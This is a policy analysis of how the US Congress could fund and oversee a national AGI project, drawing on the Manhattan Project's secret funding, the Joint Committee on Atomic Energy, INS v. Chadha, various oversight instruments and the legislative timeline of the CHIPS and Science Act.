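The Manhattan Project avoided most of these difficulties because hardly anyone in Congress knew about it. At a secret White House meeting in October 1941, President Roosevelt said he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Once the Army took over, the project drew on funds Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers and on an account called "Expediting Production".

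By 1944 the project had outgrown this arrangement, and officials feared that Germany was ahead. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science adviser Vannevar Bush met Speaker Sam Rayburn and other House leaders to ask for money. They later approached a few senators. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how the leaders put $800 million under "expediting production" in the annual military spending bill. Only seven or eight members knew what it was for. Officials phoned one senator an hour before his briefing and warned him not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson searched the record of the floor debates and found no questions about the item.

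Historians disagree about how much congressional leaders learned about the Manhattan Project. The Congressional Research Service follows General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and other experts in describing them as "completely in the dark" when they approved a "blank check". Edmondson's sources suggest otherwise. Senator Elmer Thomas recalled in his memoir his astonishment at hearing of a single bomb with the power of tens of thousands of tons of TNT. The leaders probably knew the project's purpose and price but could not check whether it was well run.

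A year later, the secret was getting harder to keep. In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (February 1945), Robert Patterson, the War Department's second-ranking official, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. The project had spent $1.2 billion and employed about 120,000 people, and members were hearing rumors of waste from their constituents. The department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the plutonium plant in Washington State. Now Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, was threatening to demand an investigation.

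Patterson responded by trying to tell Engel as little as possible. He proposed showing Engel a rough breakdown of the project's spending on land, roads and housing, and letting congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives for a tour. Engel eventually visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In the same weeks, the department was asking another subcommittee to let it move more money into the "expediting production" account. Officials answered some questions and declined to answer others, and the members didn't object.

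The $800 million took about four months to secure, from the February briefing until the annual bill became law in late June, even though the country was at war, the leadership supported the request and there was no public debate. Secrecy helped the project avoid a political fight without making Congress much faster.

### Whether hidden funding could work for AI

Congress funded secret programs during World War II and still does. The 1944 law funding the war agencies gave the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency, $57 million and let its director account for $35 million of it with only a signed certificate. The CIA has had a similar power since 1949, and other intelligence money is listed in the defense budget under vague names. Courts have been reluctant to interfere. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a taxpayer had no standing to sue for details of the CIA's spending.

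Edmondson told Statecraft that senior members of the intelligence and armed services committees tend to be discreet. But people she spoke to in Congress doubted that anyone could repeat the 1944 maneuver, because a member would want the publicity.

The harder problem is hiding a project this large. All US intelligence agencies together cost a little over $100 billion a year, and the government has to publish the total. Adding a $128 billion AGI project would more than double that figure, and reporters would ask why. In 1944, the government could hide the Manhattan Project's funding in wartime spending. That project took about 1 percent of federal spending in its peak year, while $128 billion would be closer to 2 percent today and more than a tenth of the defense budget.

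The purchases would be even harder to hide than the appropriation. A site using more electricity than New York City would need power lines, gas turbines and local permits, in a year when voters have been rejecting data centers. Orders for millions of chips would show up in the sales of a few public companies. The Manhattan Project had fenced-off towns and wartime censorship but still led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

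Keeping Congress uninformed about the Manhattan Project did not stop the Soviet Union from learning about the bomb. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* recounts that project security officers did not discover the Soviet spies at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory until late summer 1945, after the war. By then Moscow knew far more about the bomb than almost any member of Congress. Secrecy inside the project may also have slowed the work. Leo Szilard told a congressional committee that keeping teams apart had delayed an important discovery about uranium by eighteen months. Szilard had opposed the policy from the start and may have exaggerated, but even a six-month delay would be longer than the last stage of the AI takeoff in several forecasts.

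Secret funding would also give the government no new power over a lab that refuses to cooperate, so it fits only a contract program with willing companies. Even then, it would be more practical to disclose the cost and keep only the purpose secret. Congress could openly vote money for "defense computing" and put the research goals in a classified annex that only some members read.

An administration could probably conceal a few billion dollars of early work this way, enough to secure one lab and plan the rest. By the time it needed tens of billions, many members of Congress would, like Engel, want to see what they were paying for before voting for more.

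## Who would oversee the project

Neither chamber of Congress has a standing committee for AI, so nine House committees and eight Senate committees could claim part of a national AGI project:

| Part of the project | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Energy Department supercomputers and research | Science, Space, and Technology | Energy and Natural Resources |
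| Cloud companies and commercial AI | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Antitrust and patents | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| The Defense Production Act | Financial Services | Banking |
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| Espionage and theft of model weights | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Federal hiring and contracting | Oversight and Government Reform | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
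| Money | Appropriations | Appropriations |

Several congressional committees are already competing for authority over AI. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise planned to look to Energy and Commerce, the Miami Herald reported in June 2026. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, delivered at a Science subcommittee hearing, promotes a bill that would give the Commerce Department's AI testing center a basis in law. A Judiciary subcommittee heard Thierer, a think-tank researcher, call for a national AI framework. Even the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which cannot report bills, held an AI hearing, recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The 24 members of the temporary AI task force the House set up in 2024 came from 20 committees, according to the trade news site PYMNTS.

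In the House, the Speaker can send one bill to several committees and set each a deadline. The Senate normally sends the whole bill to the committee with the largest claim, and the chairs who lose out can object on the floor. In October 1945, the Truman administration's bill on atomic energy went straight to the House Military Affairs Committee, which approved it the next month. Senators refused to send it to their own military committee because that would suggest atomic energy was only a weapon. They instead created a special committee, which held its own hearings and wrote a different bill. Truman signed the special committee's bill on 1 August 1946, ten months after his administration's bill had reached Congress.

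Jurisdiction was one cause of the delay, but the senators were also divided over military control of the bomb, and Truman privately dropped his support for the first bill. Still, whichever committee got an AGI bill would have an early advantage in deciding whether the Pentagon should run the project.

Divided authority causes a different problem once a program exists. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees. Officials had to repeat testimony, and no committee was responsible for the whole department. In an AGI project, one committee might know about a new data center, another about a theft of model weights and a third about military plans for the model, without anyone putting the three together.

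Committees' responsibilities for AI already overlap. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, a senior member of Commerce and a subcommittee chairman from Armed Services write to the director of national intelligence. The director chairs the White House task force on superintelligence, and the intelligence committees oversee the director's office. One advantage of overlap is that a program's managers find it harder to win over 17 committees than one.

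### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946, by contrast, the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission also sent every bill on atomic energy to one committee of both chambers, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* calls it the only permanent joint committee in modern times with the power to report legislation.

The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. Leaders chose senior members, usually including some from the armed services and foreign affairs committees. A seat did not count against the Senate's limits on committee assignments, so senators could join without giving up another committee, and many members stayed for years. The committee employed about 20 people at a time when most committees could have only ten, and it could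 borrow more staff from the agencies it supervised.

Much of the committee's power came from one sentence of the law, which required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The word "currently" covered decisions that officials had not yet made, so members could argue with them beforehand. The commission might have ignored the same requirement if Congress had put it in a resolution instead. In 1954, Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions on the subject.

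The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept information about atomic weapons from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after he moved onto the atomic energy committee in 1971. Members of Congress outside the committee often had to accept its recommendations on trust.

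The joint committee also helped bills pass faster. It held one set of hearings and sent identical reports to both chambers, and the second chamber usually adopted the text the first had passed. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the annual authorization bills needed a conference committee, and members of the joint committee sat on those conference committees. A similar committee could save an AGI project months, though opponents could still filibuster a bill in the Senate.

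The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had an impressive record in terms of influence. After three fairly passive years, it began in late 1949 to press a cautious Atomic Energy Commission to expand. Observers have credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, the survival of the first nuclear submarine, and most of the civilian nuclear power program. It also used the Senate's power over appointments. Before John McCone became head of the commission in 1958, he had to assure the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency.

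In nearly all of these cases the committee asked for more atomic energy, sooner. Its members believed in nuclear power, and the legal scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought this sense of mission mattered more than the committee's unusual structure. Critics saw a conflict of interest. The committee's closeness to the Navy's nuclear program shocked Symington, and in 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

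By then, concern about reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons had divided the joint committee. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Other committees took over parts of the joint committee's jurisdiction, and Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977. Under *42 USC 2258*, older references to the joint committee now mean whichever House and Senate committees have jurisdiction, so oversight of atomic energy is divided among committees, as oversight of AI is today.

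An AI version of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would probably be weaker than the original. Few members of Congress in the 1950s knew or cared much about atomic energy, and the rest deferred to those who did. AI affects jobs, schools and electricity bills in every district, so members would be less willing to leave it to 18 colleagues. Standing committees would also resist. The 9/11 Commission proposed the joint committee as a model for intelligence oversight because the existing committees "lack the power, influence and sustained capability", as quoted in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004). Neither chamber adopted the idea, even three years after the September 11 attacks.

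The years after 1954 are the closest match for 2027, because a Democratic Congress then faced a Republican president, Dwight Eisenhower. Lewis Strauss, who led the commission and also advised Eisenhower, withheld some information from the committee, arguing that his advice to the president was confidential. The dispute lasted until Strauss left in 1958. An AGI project might end before Congress won a similar dispute.

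The committee could also be too supportive of the project. If members joined because they wanted the United States to build AGI before China, they might push a cautious project to go faster, as their predecessors did with the bomb. Leaders could reduce this risk by appointing some members who doubted that the project should exist, but the committee would then agree less often and have less influence.

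### What INS v. Chadha took away

From 1951, Congress took more direct control of atomic energy. The commission had to submit any plan to share secret atomic data with another country to the joint committee and then wait 30 days, so that Congress could block it. Later laws applied similar waiting periods to some decisions on secrecy, power contracts and payments to contractors. This was a form of legislative veto, in which Congress gives the executive branch a power but can cancel specific uses of it without the president's signature. The committee often got its way just by threatening to object.

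The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and the attorney general had let him stay, using a power Congress had granted. The House alone then voted to cancel that decision. The Court ruled 7–2 that a vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, so it has to pass both chambers and go to the president.

The ruling raises the number of votes Congress would need to stop part of an AGI project. If the statute lets the president approve each larger training run, Congress would have to pass a law to block one, the president would veto that law, and an override would take two-thirds of each chamber. Before 1983, the statute could have let a simple majority of one chamber stop a run. Congress can still use the current process to block foreign arms sales, but it has never blocked one this way. In 2019 it passed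 three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all three.

Waiting periods are still legal, because they only delay a decision. A 30-day wait would give members of Congress time to hold a hearing, cut off money or go to the press. But 30 days is a quarter of the last stage of the takeoff in *AI 2027*, so supporters of the project would want an emergency exception. A president could then use that exception to skip every waiting period.

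Congress could get much of its old power back by granting less at the start. The statute might authorize training runs up to a certain size and require a new law for anything larger. Larger runs would then have to wait for Congress to act, whereas under a broader grant they could go ahead unless Congress stopped them. The statute could also guarantee a vote within, say, ten days and bar a filibuster, as Congress has done for some trade agreements. Requiring a new law is probably the strongest lawful check available, but supporters of a race with China would find it the hardest to accept.

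### Other ways to watch the project

The other instruments differ in how well they protect secrets, how much their users understand about AI, how fast they work, and whether they would help if a president misused the AI. These ratings are rough:

| Instrument | Secrecy | Technical skill | Speed | Abuse by the executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Strong | Limited | Already exist | Can expose it or cut funds |
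| Briefing of eight leaders | Strongest | Very limited | Hours | Weak, since they can tell almost no one |
| Inspector general | Strong | Depends on hiring | Days for a warning, months for an audit | President can fire the inspector |
| Government Accountability Office | Good | Moderate | Months to years | Independent but only advises |
| Senate-confirmed commissioners | Strong | Depends on appointees | Months to confirm | Weak if the president can dismiss them |
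| Outside technical evaluators | More people to clear | Strongest | Days once inside | Useful if they can go to Congress |
| Reports at capability thresholds | Strong | Depends on the tests | Nearly automatic | Weak if the project tests itself |

The two **intelligence committees** would be the easiest place to start because they already have secure rooms and cleared staff. Both chambers also gave them the right to be "fully and currently informed", a phrase copied from the Atomic Energy Act. The 9/11 Commission still judged intelligence oversight dysfunctional, while the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had far more influence under the same wording. Repeating the phrase in a new statute will therefore not be enough unless members insist on answers.

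For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit the first briefing to eight leaders: the top Republican and Democrat in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. This keeps secrets well, but the eight usually can't consult their staff. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program. He could do little else except keep a sealed copy of the letter. An AI's test results would be even harder to judge without staff. The president must reconsider the restriction after 180 days, which is too late for a four-month takeoff.

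An **inspector general** works inside an agency, can demand its documents, and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. When an inspector general finds an especially serious problem, the agency's head must pass the inspector's report to Congress within seven days. This kind of oversight would suit an AGI project well if the president did not interfere with it. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

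Ordinary auditors may also look for the wrong things. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a specialized internal audit team to examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team to estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. The second team would not be responsible for reducing the risk, so it would have less reason to understate it. Both teams would still belong to the project, but a statute could let them report directly to Congress.

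The **Government Accountability Office** (GAO), Congress's own auditor, is better protected because the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years. But the GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, a label that might fit much of an AGI project. Congress would have to rule out this exception in the statute. The GAO is also slow, and members of Congress tend to give it slow work. For example, a June 2026 draft bill described by FedScoop would have it evaluate the progress of federal AI adoption.

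Because the Senate must **confirm commissioners**, it has leverage over them before they take office, as McCone's assurances showed. It has much less afterwards, particularly if the president can dismiss them at will or fill vacancies with acting officials. Confirmation also tests technical skill poorly, since few senators could question a nominee closely on how to evaluate a model.

Congress lost some of its in-house technical help when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the office in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. Hiring new staff and getting them security clearances would take months, so in the short term Congress would have to rely on **outside evaluators**. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wants the government to require independent reviewers inside AI companies right away. In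 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signers told Senate leaders that voluntary evaluations cover only what the companies allow. A government project could limit access in the same way, so evaluators would need a legal right to enter and to report to Congress without the project's permission.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the right expertise for some of this work. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends giving it at least $84 million a year, and the June draft bill would authorize $100 million. The center could tell Congress whether a model was dangerous, but as part of the executive branch, it would be badly placed to report that the president was misusing one.

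**Reporting duties** would mean Congress didn't have to guess when to ask for information. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reports at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever a model shows a listed capability, and whenever effective compute grows by a set factor. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's safety framework set the factor at 2, Anthropic's at 4 and Google DeepMind's at 6. If effective compute grew 64-fold, these rules would trigger six, three and two reports respectively. A rule based on effective compute brings more frequent reports as progress speeds up, while a quarterly rule might produce only one or two before a takeoff ended.

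The threshold for reporting should be well below the one for stopping work, so that overseers have time to react. For urgent cases, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that US intelligence set up in 1959 for critical warnings. In its first year, the system cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The project's reports would go to its board, its auditors and selected executive officials, but not to Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* similarly proposes sending companies' reports of dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. If a statute adopted either plan unchanged, a president could legally hide a new capability from Congress.

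No instrument in the table can by itself stop a president who orders the AI to spy on opponents. Someone inside the project has to notice the order and tell a member of Congress, and Congress has to be willing to withhold money or impeach. A reasonable statute would combine evaluators inside the project, automatic reports to a small bipartisan committee, and legal authority that expires unless Congress renews it.

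### A joint select committee on AI

In late 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed a joint select committee as Congress's best chance to act on the danger of automated AI research. A select committee has a specific task and is usually temporary, and a joint one has members from both chambers. Such a committee could write the authorizing statute, which could create a permanent committee to oversee the project.

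Some senators want a Senate-only committee. Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, called for a bipartisan one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a letter of 19 November to the two candidates for Democratic leader, John Hickenlooper wrote that the Senate was acting too slowly and should consider a select committee on AI with real "power and resources" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Senate Democrats were by then debating how to set limits on AI quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

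Congress can form such a committee quickly if its leaders agree. The House created its China committee on 10 January 2023, a week after the new Congress convened. The most useful precedent for a joint committee is the one on deficit reduction, which Congress created by law on 2 August 2011. Leaders named all 12 members within nine days, and the committee first met 37 days after the law passed. It had 113 days from passage to agree on a bill. Both chambers would then have had to vote on the bill, with no amendments or filibuster allowed.

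If Congress created an AI committee on 15 January 2027 with the same timetable, the committee would first meet on 21 February and have to finish its bill by 8 May. That deadline falls at the early end of the range of dates for superintelligence implied by the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

The two chambers could also create the committee by a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. The House majority could pass one in a day. In the Senate, Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. But a resolution cannot give the committee a statutory right to information from the executive branch, which is what made the atomic committee powerful. The quickest solution might be to create the committee by resolution and add that right in the first law the committee writes.

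Existing committees could also block the creation of a new one. In September 1945, the Senate took three weeks to approve, without debate, a joint committee to study atomic energy. The House never acted, because Truman's allies there preferred to keep the subject in committees they controlled. Hickenlooper tried to avoid this fight by saying the new committee would complement the existing ones. But if those committees keep their jurisdiction, the bill still has to go through them, and the select committee saves little time.

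Joint select committees also have a poor record of reaching agreement. The one on deficit reduction gave up in November 2011 without a bill, and two more, on pensions and the budget process, failed in 2018. Their members faced familiar disputes over taxes and spending, whereas the parties' positions on AI are less fixed. But Hickenlooper's letter presented the committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", which is unlikely to help recruit the four Republicans.

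Baird would rather start outside Congress, with a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts modeled on those that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. Such a commission could bring in more technical knowledge than a committee of legislators. But the 9/11 Commission took 20 months from its creation to its final report, and Congress may not build on a temporary group's work. The House AI task force finished in December 2024 with 89 recommendations. In *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force*, the Center for AI Policy urged Congress to make the task force permanent so that its members' knowledge would not go to waste, but nearly two years later senators were still asking for a committee on AI.

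## How long the CHIPS and Science Act took

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the best recent example of Congress creating and funding a large technology program to compete with China. Its main purpose is to pay companies to build semiconductor plants in the United States. Although both parties supported the idea from the start, Congress took more than two years to turn it into a funded law.

| Date | Event | Vote | Days since the first bill |
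|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2020 | Senators introduce the CHIPS for America Act | – | 0 |
| 21 July 2020 | Senate adds a version to the annual defense bill | 96–4 | 41 |
| 1 January 2021 | Defense bill becomes law over a veto, with no money for chips | House 322–87, Senate 81–13 | 205 |
| 8 June 2021 | Senate passes the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act | 68–32 | 363 |
| 4 February 2022 | House passes the America COMPETES Act | 222–210 | 604 |
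| 27 July 2022 | Senate passes a reduced bill | 64–33 | 777 |
| 28 July 2022 | House passes the same bill | 243–187 | 778 |
| 9 August 2022 | President Biden signs it | – | 790 |
| 28 February 2023 | First funding notice for chip plants | – | 993 |
| 11 December 2023 | First preliminary award | – | 1,279 |
| 15 November 2024 | First multibillion-dollar final award | – | 1,619 |
| 22 August 2025 | Intel and the government agree to turn its unpaid grants into a federal stake | – | 1,899 |

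The CHIPS and Science Act, which included funding, became law 790 days (about 26 months) after the first bill was introduced and 427 days (14 months) after the Senate passed its 2021 bill. The first large payments to chipmakers came in the last weeks of 2024, about 54 months after the first bill.

### A law with no money

John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored the first bill. According to Warner's office (2020), it offered a 40 percent tax credit for chip plants and equipment, $10 billion to match state and local incentives, and $12 billion for research. ProPublica's *S.3933* shows no major action on the bill after the day it was introduced.

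Its sponsors turned the main ideas into an amendment to the annual defense bill, and the Senate adopted the amendment six weeks after the first bill appeared (BillSponsor, *Senate Amendment 2244 to Senate Amendment 2301*). Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to the chip provisions, mainly legal protections for internet companies and the renaming of military bases. The House voted to override him (Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office, *Pelosi Statement on Congress’s Veto Override of National Defense Authorization Act*, 2021), and so did the Senate on 1 January 2021 (U.S. Congress record, 1 January 2021). *Frequently Asked Questions*, a Congressional Research Service guide to the Act (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023), lists the law as "signed" that day, but Trump never signed it.

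The sponsors had to give up the money. The final text contained no funding and did not even set targets (Thomas 2022, *Long-Awaited 'CHIPS and Science Act' Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*). It authorized the commerce secretary to give a chipmaker up to $3 billion, or more if the president certified to Congress that a larger award was necessary, but the department had no money to award for another 585 days.

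### Two chambers, two packages

Support for chip funding grew quickly in early 2021, because the pandemic had disrupted chip supplies and carmakers were cutting production. Chuck Schumer, who had just become Senate majority leader, decided to attach the chip money to a much larger package on science and competition with China, built around a research bill he had written with the Indiana Republican Todd Young. Thomas considers this decision the main reason progress was slow. It was still a sensible risk, since the chip money was popular enough to get the rest of the package passed.

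According to speeches in the Congressional Record's *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing in April 2021 and approved its part of the bill 24–4 in May. Staff handled almost 1,000 amendments in committee and on the floor, and the floor debate took three weeks. Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, June 8, 2021* (2021) records that the Senate passed the bill 68–32 that day, with 19 Republicans joining the Democrats.

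The House then took 241 days to pass its own version. House leaders wanted to protect the National Science Foundation's role in basic research, focus less directly on China, and spread research money differently among universities. They also added many provisions that had little to do with innovation. The bill was nearly 3,000 pages long and passed on party lines, except for one Republican who voted for it and one Democrat who voted against it (Ambrose 2022).

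Both packages contained the chip money, so the two chambers negotiated mostly about other things. The disputes over research often cut across party lines, and negotiators found compromises for many of them, but trade and foreign relations were harder to settle. Most members supported the chip subsidy, but its passage was delayed by the lack of agreement on other provisions that many members did not support. This delay lasted 387 days, from the Senate vote to the end of June 2022, which was nearly half of the total time.

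### How the bill stalled and what saved it

On 30 June 2022, Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, announced that there would be "no bipartisan USICA" (the Senate's package) while Democrats pursued a separate reconciliation bill on climate, energy and taxes. He had voted for the package a year earlier. Axios' *McConnell threatens to kill China competition bill* (2022) explains that he was taking advantage of how much Schumer and Biden wanted the package. Republicans soon left the negotiations. Senator John Cornyn's office (2022) blamed Schumer for risking the chip money when it was "on the five-yard line".

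The stall ended because Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat whose vote the reconciliation bill needed, said in mid-July that he would support only a narrow version dealing with health care. That removed McConnell's reason for blocking the chip money. Congress was also about to leave for its August break, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was pressing it to act by 4 August, according to Roll Call's *Semiconductor science bill passes Senate, heads to House* (2022).

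Senators dropped the disputed trade and foreign policy provisions and kept the chip money and most of the science. They also saved time by using an existing bill, H.R. 4346, as the "legislative vehicle" (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2022). The House had passed it a year earlier to fund Congress's own operations, and the Senate replaced its contents. The new text dates from 19 July, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and the Senate passed it eight days later with 17 Republican votes. Just before that, 64 senators had voted to set aside a budget-rule objection from Bernie Sanders, four more than the 60 required.

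Hours after the Senate vote, Manchin and Schumer announced that they had agreed on a large reconciliation bill after all, with $369 billion for climate and energy. Cornyn called it a betrayal and "an absolute declaration of political warfare". House Republican leaders told their members to oppose the chip bill, but 24 members voted for it anyway, Michigan Public (2022) reported. Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, had helped write the bill and said he supported its contents, but he voted against it because of the climate deal. If the news had come a day earlier, the Senate might well have fallen short of 60 votes.

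Schumer promised to bring the rest of the package to the floor in September, but the negotiators never finished it.

### Money provided and money only authorized

News reports often describe the Act as a $280 billion law, but Congress only authorized most of that. For semiconductors the Act itself appropriated $52.7 billion:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Building and equipping chip plants | $39.0 billion |
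| Commerce Department research programs | $11.0 billion |
| Defense Department research and prototypes | $2.0 billion |
| Work with foreign governments | $0.5 billion |
| Training workers | $0.2 billion |

Another $1.5 billion for wireless networks brings the total to $54.2 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The CHIPS Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary*. The Act also created a 25 percent tax credit for chip plants, which budget officials expected to cost about $24 billion, and authorized about $200 billion, mostly for science.

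The CHIPS funding is a useful model for an AGI project because Congress approved five years of it in one vote. Of the Commerce Department's $50 billion, $24 billion was available for fiscal 2022, and the rest arrived in yearly portions through fiscal 2026 without another bill. Congress labeled all of it emergency spending, although the plants were not expected to open for years. The department could also use up to $6 billion of the grant money to cover expected losses on as much as $75 billion of loans.

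The science agencies had to return to Congress every year, and they did much worse. The National Science Foundation had the largest target, about $81 billion over five years:

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.8 billion | 49% |

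Over these four years, the foundation received about $25 billion less than the Act had authorized. The 2023 deal to raise the federal debt limit capped most annual spending, and no one in Congress was willing to cut other programs to make room. A new program of regional technology hubs has received an even smaller share of its intended funding, roughly a tenth of the Act's five-year target of about $10 billion.

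Supporters of an AGI project would therefore need to put the money in the authorizing statute itself, even if that made the bill harder to pass.

### From signature to first payment

The Commerce Department published a strategy for the chip money within a month of the signing. It issued its first funding notice, for commercial chip plants, on 28 February 2023, more than six months after the Act became law. By 3 April, NIST, the department's standards institute, had published *CHIPS for America FAQs* (2023) for applicants. The department had still not announced any awards for chip plants by 19 September 2023, when the House Science Committee called Commerce Secretary Raimondo to a hearing and asked whether the programs were moving "quickly, effectively, and efficiently".

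The department made its first preliminary award on 11 December 2023, offering $35 million for a BAE Systems plant in New Hampshire that makes chips for fighter jets. Preliminary awards were not binding, and the department still had to check each company's finances and plans and negotiate a contract. It completed the first contract in September 2024, awarding $123 million to Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota. The large awards became final after the presidential election. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, received $6.6 billion on 15 November, and Intel received $7.86 billion on 26 November.

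Even after finalizing an award, the department paid it out in installments as the company reached construction and production milestones. TSMC had received $1.5 billion by the end of 2024, and Intel had received $2.2 billion by late January 2025.

The first large award came 27 months after the signing, for several reasons. The department had to hire an office of financial and technical specialists, for which Congress let it use up to 2 percent of the money. It also had to write rules to stop recipients from expanding advanced production in China, which it did not finish until September 2023. Some projects faced federal environmental reviews until Congress exempted many of them in October 2024. The department was also careful because a bad deal with one company could waste several billion dollars.

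The Pentagon moved faster with its smaller share because it used an existing contracting arrangement and didn't have to set up an office first. On 20 September 2023, the day after Raimondo's hearing, it announced $238 million for eight regional research hubs. The tax credit was simpler still, because a company didn't have to compete for a grant and could claim the credit for any qualifying plant that opened after 2022.

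The law also had an effect before the government paid out the money. Intel postponed a groundbreaking ceremony in Ohio in June 2022, while the bill was stuck in Congress, and held it a month after Biden signed the law. The company was willing to start building before it had a contract because it expected the money. An AI lab might likewise begin preparing secure data centers once Congress had appropriated the money, though it would probably want a firm contract before giving up its commercial business.

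The terms of Intel's award also changed after the company had agreed to them. On 22 August 2025, the Trump administration and Intel announced that the government would take about 10 percent of the company in return for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's CHIPS grants, and the rest came from a related military program. Intel got its money sooner and no longer had to meet some of the original conditions, but its shareholders gave up part of the company for funds it had expected to receive as grants. A lab joining a national project would have to consider that the next administration might reopen its contract.

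### Whether an AGI bill would move faster or slower

If a member introduced an AGI bill on 3 January 2027 and it took the same 790 days, it would become law on 3 March 2029, six weeks after the next president took office. The first large payments would follow in the middle of 2031. The bill would also have expired when that Congress ended in January 2029. The chip program survived a change of Congress because the defense law had already authorized it.

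There are good reasons to think Congress could move faster than this. Very little of the delay was about whether to subsidize chips. Thomas judged that the funding looked likely to pass throughout, and members could use it to attract votes for a larger package because a few more months would do little harm. Once they wanted to finish, they went from the new text to the president's signature in 21 days. In a takeoff, the harm from waiting would be far more obvious.

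But those 21 days depended on two years of earlier work. The grant program was already in law, both chambers had voted for the money, and negotiators had settled most of the science provisions. Congress has done no comparable work on a national AGI project, so if a crisis came tomorrow, members would have to start with the questions that the chip bill's sponsors began to answer in 2020.

Urgency could also make senators more tempted to hold up a bill. McConnell threatened the chip bill because Democrats badly wanted it. A president who believed the country had six months to build AGI safely would want an AGI bill even more, and any group of 41 senators could demand a great deal in return for not blocking it. Whether they would dare to probably depends on whether they believed the forecast. Senators who thought takeoff was years away would treat the bill like any other, except that its sponsor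 would be unusually desperate to pass it.

The main argument that an AGI bill would be slower is that the CHIPS Act took nothing from anyone. Companies could choose whether to apply, and more than 100 chief executives urged Congress to pass it. Cornyn could point to new plants in Texas, and other senators hoped for plants in Ohio and New York. Its critics had few powerful allies, even though Sanders on the left and the House Republican leader Kevin McCarthy on the right both called it a "blank check". A bill to merge the labs would give some of the country's richest companies a strong reason to fight it, and their investors and cloud customers reasons to join them.

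An AGI project on the Manhattan Project's scale would also cost more, at $128 billion a year, roughly twelve times the chip appropriation of about $10.5 billion a year over five years. Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2021 and 2022, but they will not control all three in 2027.

Another reason for caution about the 26 months is that the CHIPS Act passed, and most bills never do. Its timetable therefore leaves out the possibility that Congress would argue for two years and pass nothing.

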